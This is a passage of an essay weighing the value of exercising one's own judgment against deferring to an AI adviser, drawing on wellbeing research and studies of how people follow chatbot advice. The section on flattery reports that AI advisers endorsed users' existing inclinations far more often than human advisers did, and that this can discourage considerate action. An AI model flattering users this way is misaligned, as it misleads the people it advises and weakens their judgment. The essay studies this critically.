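Even if relying on an adviser weakens judgment, the harm depends on how often the adviser is unavailable or wrong. Suppose the nephew will face a hundred important decisions, and the adviser fails him in some of them. For simplicity, suppose also that he never rejects good advice and that every mistake is equally bad. When the adviser fails him, he decides correctly 6 times out of 10 if he has kept up his judgment, and only 2 times out of 10 if he hasn't. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

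If the adviser fails in 10 of every hundred decisions, a person who relies on the advice makes 4 mistakes with good judgment and 8 without it, so losing that judgment adds 4 mistakes. If the adviser fails in 1 of every hundred, the person averages 0.4 mistakes with good judgment and 0.8 without it, so losing it adds only 0.4.

He also has to keep up his judgment. Suppose he can do this by making ten of the hundred decisions alone and relying on the adviser for the other ninety, and that he gets six of the ten right.

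| What he does | Expected mistakes if the adviser fails in 10% | Expected mistakes if it fails in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Defers every time and loses his judgment | 8 | 0.8 |
| Makes ten decisions alone and keeps his judgment | 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 | 4 + 0.36 = 4.36 |
| Thinks each decision through before consulting the adviser, and keeps his judgment | 4 | 0.4 |

With the worse adviser, practising alone leads to about as many mistakes overall as deferring. With the better one, it leads to more than five times as many, because he makes most of them while practising. Thinking first and consulting afterwards gives the best results with either adviser, but with the better one he would think through a hundred decisions to avoid 0.4 of a mistake on average, and he could reasonably decide to spend that time on something else.

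The average failure rate can understate the danger. An adviser may fail mainly in unusual situations, where decisions are also likely to matter most. If its one failure in a hundred came in a decision ten times as important as the rest, losing his judgment would harm the nephew as much as it did with the worse adviser. Failures could also come together, for instance if the company that runs the adviser changed it to serve its own interests. He would then need his own judgment to notice the change and to make many decisions in a row. These are good reasons to keep some skill in reserve.

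These are still reasons of insurance, though, and insurance is worth less as the danger shrinks. The case for the nephew learning to judge then depends more on valuing the ability, or its use, for its own sake. The table gives a rough idea of how much value that would take. With the better adviser, each of the ten decisions he makes alone adds about 0.36 of a mistake on average, so deciding for himself is worthwhile only if it has at least that much value to him in some other way.

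## Whether choosing for oneself raises wellbeing

A person who decides for herself may make more mistakes than one who follows a good adviser, but she might still be happier. Psychologists have collected a lot of evidence on this, mostly through research on self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s. According to the theory, people thrive when they satisfy three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling effective at what they do) and relatedness (caring about others and feeling cared for).

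### Why willingly taken advice can satisfy the need for autonomy

In this theory, people are autonomous when they endorse what they are doing and do it willingly, even if someone else had the idea. *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes* (Hagger and Star, 2026) describes a continuum from controlled to autonomous motives. The woman with the AI adviser has a controlled motive if she moves because her brother will otherwise stop speaking to her, or because she would feel guilty if she stayed. Her motive is autonomous if she moves because she thinks her father's care matters, because going fits the kind of person she is, or because she enjoys his company.

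She could therefore decide by herself and still lack autonomy in this sense, if guilt drove the decision, or gladly accept the adviser's recommendation and have plenty of it. Slemp, Field and colleagues (2024), in *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs and Their Relations With Motivation, Well-Being*, list offering choices as one of several ways a parent, teacher or manager can support someone's autonomy. Others include giving a good reason for a request, acknowledging the person's feelings, and avoiding words like "must" and "should". An adviser that did all this might support the woman's autonomy even if she followed every recommendation.

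Psychologists usually measure autonomy by asking people how far they agree with statements about themselves. *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2017) gives examples from the main questionnaires, including "My choices are based on my true interests and values" and a statement about feeling "free to decide for myself how to live my life". Neither statement measures how much of the thinking a person does, so a woman who always defers to an adviser could honestly agree with both. She chose an adviser that serves her values, and she is still free to decide for herself, just as the fasting person in Sen's example is free to eat.

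Yu and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Van Petegem and others that measured endorsement and independence separately and found that only endorsement predicted wellbeing. Exercising one's own judgment is different from both, since someone can think hard while relying on advice, or endorse a decision without having thought about it. Findings about "autonomy" in this literature therefore don't establish whether exercising practical judgment raises wellbeing.

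### How closely autonomy and wellbeing go together

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found that people who feel more autonomous also report higher wellbeing. Yu and colleagues combined studies of autonomy in life generally, from the United States and East Asia. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024), in *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth*, combined studies of schoolchildren. Slemp and colleagues examined support for autonomy from other people, and *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting* (2024) examined support from parents.

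| Meta-analysis | What the researchers related to wellbeing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Feeling autonomous in life generally (12,906 people) | 0.46 |
| Vite and colleagues | Feeling autonomous, among schoolchildren (74 studies) | 0.37 |
| Slemp and colleagues | Other people's support for one's autonomy (17,083 people; the measure was life satisfaction) | 0.42 |
| *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting* | Parents' support for a child's autonomy | 0.30 |

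These are fairly strong correlations for psychology. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.46 means that about 65 of every 100 people with above-average autonomy also have above-average wellbeing, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Hagger and Star found a similar pattern in the newest meta-analysis, which covers 192 studies of workplaces. Employees who felt their managers supported their needs tended to have more autonomous motives, and those with more autonomous motives tended to do better on measures such as wellbeing and job satisfaction. The strength of these links varied with the kind of work and the country.

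For autonomy as endorsement, at least, the evidence does not support the argument by critics such as Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama that autonomy is a Western ideal and should matter less to people in more collectivist societies. Yu and colleagues found that the correlation between autonomy and wellbeing did not differ significantly between the United States and East Asia, and the parenting study found that support for autonomy went with children's wellbeing at every level of national individualism. Vite and colleagues found a stronger correlation among schoolchildren in East Asia (0.45) than in the United States and Canada (0.27). They suggest that people may benefit more from autonomy where they get less of it.

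The evidence is geographically limited. *Being as Having, Loving, and Doing* attempts a universal theory of wellbeing but acknowledges that the overwhelming majority of the research it draws on comes from North America and Europe. Vite and colleagues sorted their studies into regions that did not include Africa or Latin America.

A bigger problem is that correlations do not show causation. Cheerfulness may make people feel free, and people with money and good health have more reason both to feel free and to be satisfied. People also tend to rate their autonomy and their wellbeing in the same sitting, so a good mood can raise both scores. Slemp and colleagues found that the link between receiving support for autonomy and feeling autonomous weakened slightly as the time between the two measurements grew. Vite and colleagues found signs that studies with weaker results had gone unpublished,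 so the true correlation among schoolchildren may be lower than 0.37.

### What happens when experimenters offer a choice

Experiments are better at showing causes, because the researcher decides who gets a choice. Patall, Cooper and Robinson combined 41 such studies in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (2008). In a typical one, some people picked three puzzles out of six, while others worked on puzzles that the experimenter assigned. The researchers then measured how long each group kept solving puzzles once they were free to stop.

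Choice increased people's motivation to do a task for its own sake by 0.30 standard deviations, which would put the average person who had a choice ahead of about 62% of those who had none. Correcting for studies that were probably missing reduced the effect to between 0.21 and 0.24. The effect was larger for children (0.55) than for adults (0.25), and it disappeared when people received a reward that was not itself part of the choice.

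Motivation to do puzzles is different from wellbeing, and only one of the 41 studies measured satisfaction, in that case with the task. It found an effect of 0.08, but the margin of error was wide enough that choice could have made people noticeably more satisfied or noticeably less. The results on learning are also a little discouraging for Mill. People who had a choice felt considerably more competent (0.59), but the effect on what they learned was small and not statistically significant (0.10).

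More surprisingly, choices that made no difference to what people were learning or practising, such as which music to play during an exercise class, had a larger effect (0.59) than choices that did bear on the task (0.24). Picking a song takes hardly any practical judgment, so the benefit was probably not the good that Aristotle and Mill had in mind. Similarly, letting the woman choose her adviser's voice and screen colour might make her enjoy using it more without helping her decide about her father.

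Patall and colleagues describe experiments in which Moller, Deci and Ryan compared people who chose freely with people whom the experimenters subtly pressed towards one option. Choosing freely helped people persist at a later task, but choosing under pressure seemed to tire them. An adviser that leaves the final decision to the woman but plainly steers her towards one answer might therefore give her the strain of choosing with few of the benefits.

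Choosing can also make people like what they chose. In a 1965 study, people found it less unpleasant to eat grasshoppers when they felt they had chosen to. If the woman decides for herself and is glad of it later, part of her satisfaction may come from having made the choice herself. Her satisfaction still counts as a benefit for a hedonist, but it's weak evidence that she chose well.

### Too many options

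Some well-known research suggests that people can have too much choice. In a supermarket experiment published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table with either 24 jams or six. The larger display drew more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped at it bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one, according to strategy+business. Even allowing for the larger display's popularity, shoppers were more than six times as likely to buy jam when the smaller display was out.

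Later studies often failed to find a similar effect. Scheibehenne, Todd and Greifeneder (2010), in *Can there ever be too many options?*, combined 63 experimental conditions covering 5,036 people and found an average effect of virtually zero. The results varied widely, though, with extra options helping in some studies and hurting in others. Jarrett (2009), in *Is less always more?* for the British Psychological Society, describes experiments in which the same team tested 598 people choosing among restaurants, charities and music downloads.

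Having many options can do harm in particular conditions even when the average effect is near zero. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 99 results, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman found that many options are more likely to cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to choose with little effort. For example, someone who knows she likes apricot jam can find it as easily among 24 jars as among six.

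At least the first three conditions fit the woman's decision. She is comparing very different goods, the decision is difficult, and she isn't sure how much her work matters to her. If the adviser gave her 24 arrangements for her father's care, with a page on each, she might well put off deciding until he fell ill again. But this is a reason to narrow or organise the options. She would probably think better about three good arrangements than about 24, so the adviser could show her three and leave her to judge among them.

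### When someone else decides

The jam experiment compares more choice with less. A few studies come closer to the woman's situation because they compare people who choose for themselves with people who have someone else choose for them.

In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), Iyengar and Lepper gave children in the United States word puzzles. Some children chose the type of puzzle themselves, while others were told that the experimenter had chosen for them, or that their mother had. According to figures that Patall and colleagues compiled, white American children spent far longer on the puzzles in their free time when they had chosen for themselves than when either adult had. Asian American children also preferred their own choice to the experimenter's, by 1.15 standard deviations. But they did best when their mother had chosen, spending more time on the puzzles than when they chose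 for themselves (by 1.06 standard deviations) and solving more of them (by 1.15).

Each of these comparisons involved only about 35 children, and some effects were so large that Patall and colleagues scaled them down before combining them with other results. Still, the experiment suggests that people can be at least as motivated by someone else's choice as by their own if they feel close to the person who made it. This fits self-determination theory, because a child who loves and trusts her mother may readily endorse what her mother picks. The experiment gives less support to letting an AI adviser choose, because the adviser may seem more like the experimenter than like a mother. Choosing a type of puzzle also takes so little judgment that the results are weak evidence about letting a mother choose her daughter's career.

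For *Tragic Choices* (2009), Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar interviewed French and American parents whose newborn babies had died after life support was withdrawn. Parents usually make this decision in the United States, while in France doctors usually make it unless the parents object. The American parents expressed more guilt and doubt, and many kept wondering whether they should have decided differently. The French parents more often felt that nothing else could have been done.

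French and American parents differ in many ways besides who decides, so Botti, Orfali and Iyengar also ran experiments in which people imagined being in the parents' place. Those who imagined making the decision felt worse than those who imagined doctors making it. Yet participants resented the thought of not being allowed to decide, even though they disliked having to.

This is probably the best evidence that deciding for oneself can make a person less happy. Theories of wellbeing disagree about what follows from it. A hedonist should conclude that, other things being equal, the French arrangement is better for parents. A desire theorist can't be so sure, because people may want the decision to be theirs even though it will hurt. Someone who accepts the constitutive claim could say that parents who decide do something for their child that nobody else can do for them, and that their pain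 doesn't cancel its value. It would be harder to claim that deciding left the grieving parents better off.

The woman's decision is much less terrible, but it could leave her with a similar kind of guilt. If she stays and her father dies within the year, she may feel less guilty because she followed a recommendation. Or she might feel worse, if she came to think she owed it to him to decide for herself instead of leaving it to software. The study isn't enough to predict her reaction, because parents who leave such a decision to a doctor are following an accepted practice, and none exists yet for leaving a father's care to an AI adviser.

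In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt reports an experiment in which people who were struggling with a decision tossed a virtual coin on a website. They made more than 20,000 tosses, on decisions that included whether to leave a job or end a relationship. Nobody had to follow the result, but those whose toss came up for a change were more likely to make one. For important decisions, they were also happier six months later than those whose toss came up for carrying on as before.

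Because the coin toss was random, the people who got "change" were otherwise much like the rest. The change is therefore the likely reason they were happier, although people pleased with the outcome may also have been more willing to answer Levitt's later surveys. The result suggests that people who are torn over a large decision are too cautious, as Conly's account of human error would predict. If a random coin toss can help them, a well-informed adviser might help them more.

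This counts against the claim that deciding for oneself leads to better outcomes. It tells us much less about the value of choosing, because everyone in the experiment had a coin to consult. Levitt compared people whose toss came up for change with people whose toss came up against it, not with people who thought the matter through alone. The result also doesn't show that the woman should move. People torn over whether to leave an unhappy relationship may gain from a push that would not help someone who has to leave work and friends she likes.

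In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz asked what people would give up to keep a decision in their own hands. They put people in pairs and let the first member of each pair keep a decision about a risky project or hand it to the second. They began by finding out how much effort the second member would have to promise before the first would hand over the decision. Later they asked the first member to price the two resulting gambles, one from keeping the decision and one from handing it over, without mentioning who would be in control.

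Suppose a player values the first gamble at £6 and the second at £7. She had found them equally attractive when only the first came with control, so control must have been worth £1 to her. Most people in the experiment valued control this way. On average, they gave it up only for a gamble worth about 17% more than the one that came with control.

So people will accept somewhat worse results in order to decide for themselves, even when the decision is only about money. This supports the view that they want control for its own sake. On a desire theory of wellbeing, that is enough to make control good for them. But people can want things that aren't good for them, and a preference for control need not be a preference for exercising judgment.

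### What a wellbeing score can test

The general claim that people who decide for themselves will feel happier does not hold up well in these studies. People who feel they are acting willingly tend to be happier, but they can feel this while following advice. Being offered a small choice makes people keener on a task, but making a terrible choice seems to make them feel worse. A hedonist advising the woman would have to ask what this particular decision would be like for her, and might be good at predicting that.

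The constitutive claim is harder to test because researchers have to decide what counts as wellbeing before they can measure it. Yu and colleagues left out questionnaires that treat things such as personal growth and purpose as part of happiness, because they considered these measures "somewhat value-laden" and thought people may not agree that these are desirable ways to live. One such questionnaire is the well-known one by the psychologist Carol Ryff, which includes autonomy among its six scales and defines it largely as thinking for oneself and resisting social pressure.

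Suppose researchers gave both types of questionnaire to the woman's friends, half of whom follow an AI adviser in everything. The friends who think for themselves would score higher on Ryff's scales partly because the scales count thinking for oneself as a component of wellbeing, which is close to the constitutive claim itself. A measure of pleasure and life satisfaction would avoid this circularity, but it leaves out the exercise of judgment, which is the good that the claim is about. It would therefore show no loss in a friend who had stopped exercising her judgment and was just as cheerful as before.

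Even self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a need and not just as something people happen to enjoy, identifies needs by their effects. *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* explains that, under the theory, satisfying a need should make people feel better, frustrating it should make them feel worse, and satisfying it over a long period should help them function well. If autonomy had no effect on how people felt or functioned, it would not qualify as a need, whereas the constitutive claim says that exercising judgment would be part of a good life even then.

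In *Clarifying the Concept of Well-Being*, Martela and Sheldon (2019) describe the satisfaction of psychological needs as the common core that connects eudaimonic wellbeing, or living well, with feeling well. Someone could draw the bolder conclusion that autonomy is part of flourishing after all. But this would still be autonomy as endorsement, which the woman would have in full if she gladly followed every recommendation without weighing any. This view is therefore closer to Dworkin's than to Aristotle's.

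Defenders of the constitutive claim can therefore dismiss a finding that people who defer are more satisfied, on the grounds that satisfaction doesn't measure the good they have in mind. But they can't then cite the correlation of 0.46 as evidence for their view, because that would treat satisfaction as a measure of that good.

Wellbeing research can still bear on the claim indirectly. Aristotle expected people who live well to enjoy it. If people who judged well, and had good lives in other respects, were reliably miserable because they had to judge, he would have to explain why. Nobody has found this, and the parents in *Tragic Choices* are not an example, since their situation would have been dreadful whoever decided. Evidence could challenge Mill's view more easily, because researchers could apply his test for higher pleasures. They could ask people to spend six months following an adviser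 on every important matter and six months deciding for themselves, then see which they wanted to continue. If nearly all chose the adviser, a follower of Mill would struggle to maintain that the pleasures of deciding were higher, although a follower of Aristotle could reply that people had got used to being comfortable.

Satisfaction scores can also help show how much satisfaction people lose by exercising their own judgment. The distinctness reading allows trade-offs between judgment and other goods, so it matters whether deciding will give the woman one bad week or years of guilt. This difference would not matter to someone who thinks judgment always outweighs every other good.

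## What people do with AI advice about their lives

Most research on choice and wellbeing predates AI advice. Researchers have recently begun to study how often people follow this advice and how they feel afterwards. It is harder to find out whether people are weighing the advice or just adopting it.

### Following advice after one conversation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the largest trial (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, and each talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth discussed a hobby or interest. The eight advice groups differed in whether the researchers had told the model to emphasise safety, to give concrete suggestions,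 and to use personal details that participants had supplied.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave the hobby group suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Apparently most people who get a friendly suggestion will later say they acted on it, even when little is at stake. The gap of 16 percentage points between the groups is therefore better evidence that people take AI seriously on personal matters than the 75.6% alone.

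Personal details raised the figure slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed advice that an AI model had rated as high-stakes about as often as they followed trivial advice, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice they got. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users do not rely on AI less when more could go wrong. They may be right, but few people can change careers within three weeks, so someone advised to do so might count updating her CV as following the advice.

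The advice did not make people happier than talking about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true of those who followed suggestions about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely to act on advice and also more likely to feel better. Since every group talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than asking a friend or keeping the problem to oneself.

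The trial has other limits. Participants may have misremembered what they did, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Each had only one conversation, with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and a filter replaced the few replies it flagged as harmful. A newer model might give better advice, and people who consult a model every day might treat its advice differently.

The main difficulty for the constitutive claim is that the question "Did you follow the advice?" does not separate the third degree of reliance from the fourth. Suppose the woman thinks about her adviser's recommendation for two weeks, comes to agree with it and moves. She will say yes, and so will someone who followed the recommendation without thinking about it. Someone who would have moved anyway might also say yes.

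### Advice that moves nobody

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and decided in advance how much of it they would keep and how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest had no advice.

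On average, people gave £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice. These differences were not statistically significant, but with fewer than 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few pounds. Among those who got advice, the amount they had planned to give beforehand strongly predicted what they gave.

Yet people rated the AI as considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, who wrote about an eighth as much. The AI adapted its recommendations to the person it was talking to, which may explain why it had so little effect. When Maier and colleagues asked the model outright how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, when it suggested a figure at all, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

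Some of the people in the UK trial may similarly have "followed" advice that was close to what they already intended to do. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. People also probably know roughly how much of £97 they want to keep, whereas the woman doesn't know whether to move, so an adviser might influence her more.

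### Flattery

If someone tells an adviser what she intends to do, hears that it is a fine idea and then does it, she has handed over little of her deliberation, but nobody has tested her view. In the donation experiment, 87% of the AI advisers endorsed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. Hardly any adviser of either kind challenged the person outright. People thought advisers who agreed with them were less manipulative.

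Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that AI systems flatter people more than human advisers do. Maier and colleagues object that most of the human advice in that comparison came from Reddit, an online forum where people expect to argue. They avoided this problem in their own experiment by giving human and AI advisers similar instructions, and still found a large gap.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues also found that flattering advice about conflicts with other people can make users less willing to act considerately. If the woman complains that her brother does nothing for their father, and her adviser tells her she is quite right, she may be less inclined to ring her brother and ask why.

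It is less clear whether flattery makes people follow advice. In the UK trial, a general measure of the model's flattery and over-agreeableness did not predict whether people followed its advice. Luettgau and colleagues later divided the measure into parts and found that people who received more outright flattery followed advice more often, but they had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation.

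People often seek advice because, as Aristotle observed, they don't trust themselves to decide alone. An adviser that flatters them by agreeing with whatever they say makes them more confident in the opinion they distrusted, even though it may seem to respect their judgment by leaving them free to reject its recommendation.

But people don't always look for agreement. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them how three AI advisers answered eight everyday dilemmas. The first adviser shared the person's values and recommended the decision those values seemed to favour. The second recommended the same decision based on different values, and the third shared the person's values but recommended a different decision. For example, if a parent who put family first was considering a promotion,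 the third adviser would recommend taking it because the extra money would help her care for her children.

When people chose which adviser to ask, they picked the one that shared only their values 40% of the time, and each of the others about 30%. They may have wanted someone who cared about the same things but would challenge their conclusion. However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire. A parent who values family might already think she should take the promotion, so an adviser who recommended it would be agreeing with her.

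### Conversations in which people hand the decision over

In these experiments, people talked to an AI or read its advice because researchers had asked them to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined what people do of their own accord. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with it during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, Claude's developer.

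The researchers call a person "disempowered" in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. Anthropic gives approximate rates in its summary of the research.

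| Potential distortion | What happens in the conversation | Moderate cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI could lead the user to a false picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user leaves it to the AI to say what is right or what matters. | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves decisions or actions that involve her values to the AI. | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

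The rates are low partly because many people use Claude for programming, where such questions rarely come up. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion.

These figures are shares of conversations, so they don't show what proportion of people hand over their judgment. A man who consults Claude before every message to his girlfriend might account for dozens of conversations, while a woman who moves to another city on its recommendation might account for one. The line between moderate and severe is also rough. The classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but with only four levels, random guesses would do that at least half the time.

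Anthropic reports that users in these conversations were generally not being pushed. They asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and usually accepted the answer. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending them, and users came back for the next message. These users were at or very close to the fourth degree of reliance, but not at the fifth, because they still asked for each message and, as far as one can tell from the transcripts, sent it themselves.

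Some people who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may never tell Claude.

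For an Aristotelian who defends the constitutive claim, the figures on potential distortion of values and actions are more informative than the figures on regret, because they count cases in which people hand over their judgment, however well those cases turn out. Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that deferring is not in itself disempowering. By their definition, the woman could defer to Claude for the rest of her life without being disempowered, provided it always told her to do what she would have chosen after careful thought. Dworkin could accept that if she endorsed the arrangement, but Aristotle could not, because the reasoning would not be hers.

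Users seemed to like handing decisions over. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had gone on to judge or act in ways untrue to their values. Regret was often one of those signs, so the lower ratings are not surprising. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

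The high ratings show how people felt about the conversations at the time, and those who regretted the messages they sent may have been pleased at first too. A desire theorist of wellbeing might still take the ratings as some evidence that deferring is good for the people who gave them. The ratings also give companies a commercial reason to supply verdicts, although Sharma and colleagues found that a model of human preferences of the kind used to train Claude neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

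### Signs that people still weigh advice

Other experiments suggest that people keep some control over how much they rely on AI. In a 2026 paper in *Cognition*, Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. Akbulut and colleagues report that people seldom adopted the advice when the justification was bad. Those people must have paid some attention to the reasons, which puts them at the third degree.

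They may not have paid much attention, though. Rejecting a poor argument takes less judgment than weighing a good one against one's own view. A capable system can produce a plausible case for almost any recommendation, so people who check only whether an argument sounds reasonable will rarely reject its advice.

People also distinguish between asking an adviser and letting it act. Park and colleagues asked participants which of the three advisers, if any, they would use for various tasks. When the task was to give advice, 12% of answers rejected all three, compared with 38% when it was to act on the person's behalf. Reluctance therefore rises towards the fifth degree, although most answers still accepted at least one adviser. The tasks were imaginary, so participants lost no convenience by refusing, and people may be less cautious when an adviser offers to handle a real and tedious problem.

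### Five days of advice about relationships

People might weigh AI advice at first and gradually stop. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships, including topics such as setting boundaries and showing appreciation, for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had a summary of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the third.

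People in all three groups said they were more willing to take the chatbot's advice as the days passed, though the daily increase was small. They also came to see it as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. They may have been moving from the third degree towards the fourth, or they may have been sensibly giving more weight to an adviser that had proved helpful, without thinking any less about its advice.

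Unfortunately, two of the groups also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, though the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that uses a file of personal data may seem more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. This is plausible but doesn't explain why comfort also fell in the group whose chatbot had no information about them.

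Every group used a chatbot, so the changes could have come from discussing relationships every day or from answering the same questions repeatedly. If the decline in comfort is real, it would matter to the woman even if her judgment didn't get worse. A friend who has looked after a dying parent could tell her what it was like, and might also offer to visit.

### What nobody has measured

The longest of these experiments lasted five days, and the UK trial followed people for up to three weeks after a single conversation. McCord's ratchet, in which people rely more on an adviser as their own judgment falls behind, would take years to develop, as would any deskilling of the woman's nephew. Sharma and colleagues had far more data, but they examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether the same person deferred more over time.

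None of the studies tested an adviser like the woman's, which predicts the results of her choices better than she does. Luettgau and colleagues know whether people said they followed the advice, but not whether it was better than what those people would otherwise have done. That would be hard to find out, because professionals would probably struggle to agree on which advice is best. The clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors who rated advice to help build the study's filter agreed little about how harmful it was. They scored between 0.11 and 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

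No one has measured how well people deliberate with such an adviser, either. The donation experiment came closest, because Maier and colleagues asked people what they planned to give before they talked to anyone. But the amount doesn't show how well someone deliberated, since one person can settle on £30 after thinking hard about what malaria does to children and another because it sounded about right. Researchers could ask people facing a real decision to write down what matters in it, before and after they consult an adviser. They could then see whether people noticed more, could answer an objection the adviser had not raised, and could still explain their choice a year later.

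## Whether one's own judgment is worth exercising when it gives worse results

Suppose the woman does have an adviser that is better than she is at running her life. It forecasts more accurately and weighs her father's needs against her work more wisely, and she knows this. The results claim then gives her no reason to decide for herself, and at 41 the growth claim gives her little. To justify deciding for herself, she needs to think that exercising her judgment is worth something even when it gives worse results. How much it must be worth depends on how its value combines with the value of everything else.

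### Three ways of weighing judgment against results

If she has a hundred decisions left to make, each with one right option, she would get 60 right and the adviser would get 80, as in the earlier example. She therefore loses, on average, a fifth of what is at stake by deciding for herself. The points below are invented and measure only what is good for her.

| Kind of decision | How many | What the right choice adds | Average cost of deciding for herself |
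|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as which phone to buy | 80 | 1 point | 0.2 |
| Substantial, such as a mortgage | 15 | 5 points | 1 |
| Life-shaping, including whether to move for her father | 5 | 20 points | 4 |

Exercising one's own judgment could be one good added to others, something a flourishing life needs a minimum amount of, or a good that no gain outweighs. What someone should do when her own judgment gives worse results depends on which view is right, and also on details that the view's defenders seldom supply.

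| How judgment counts | Whether to move | The hundred decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Added to other goods, at 0.5 points for every decision | Defer | Keep the 80 minor ones |
| Added to other goods, at 6 points for a life-shaping decision and 0.1 for any other | Decide | Keep the 5 life-shaping ones |
| A threshold of 30 decisions of any kind | Defer | Keep 30 minor ones, at a cost of 6 points |
| A threshold of 3 life-shaping decisions | Defer, if she makes 3 of the others herself | Keep 3, at a cost of 12 points |
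| No gain outweighs it | Decide | Keep all 100, at a cost of 51 points |

The first row is roughly the reverse of what Aristotle or Mill would want. If every exercise of judgment is equally valuable, she should choose her own phone and let the adviser decide where she lives, because mistakes about phones do little harm. Making the value proportional to the stakes doesn't help, since she should then keep either every decision or none. To get the second row, a defender of the constitutive claim has to say that the value of making some decisions oneself is far more than proportional to their stakes.

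Even then, she should often give way. Suppose she reaches her own conclusion before asking the adviser. On the earlier figures, the two will agree in 56 cases out of 100, and in those she loses nothing by using her own judgment. In the other 44, the adviser will be right 32 times, so insisting on her own view loses her about 9 points on average, more than the 6 that deciding is worth. If acting on her own conclusion counts in full when the adviser shares it, thinking first and yielding when they disagree is worth about 3.4 points more than deferring outright, while ignoring the adviser is worth only 2 points more than deferring.

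The threshold view is a numerical form of the necessity reading, and it has a similar problem with trivial choices. A person could reach a threshold of 30 decisions by choosing her own lunches, and leave decisions about her career and her father to the adviser. A threshold of life-shaping decisions is easier to believe. How much her choice matters then depends on the rest of her life, which seems right, since a woman who chose her own career, husband and city has less to lose by deferring now than one whose parents chose all three. But the threshold can't plausibly be sharp, because it would be odd if a life with two such decisions failed to flourish and one with three succeeded.

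The last row uses the strongest form of the priority reading, which Griffin calls trumping. Arrhenius (2015), in *Value Superiority*, calls it strong superiority, and uses "weak superiority" for the more moderate relation of discontinuity. If judgment is strongly superior to comfort, the woman should make all hundred decisions herself, even if that lost her 51,000 points. She should defer only to protect her own later judgment. Suppose one decision is about surgery, the wrong choice would kill her, and she has fifty decisions still to come. Choosing alone makes her death 20 percentage points more likely, so she would lose ten future decisions on average in order to keep this one.

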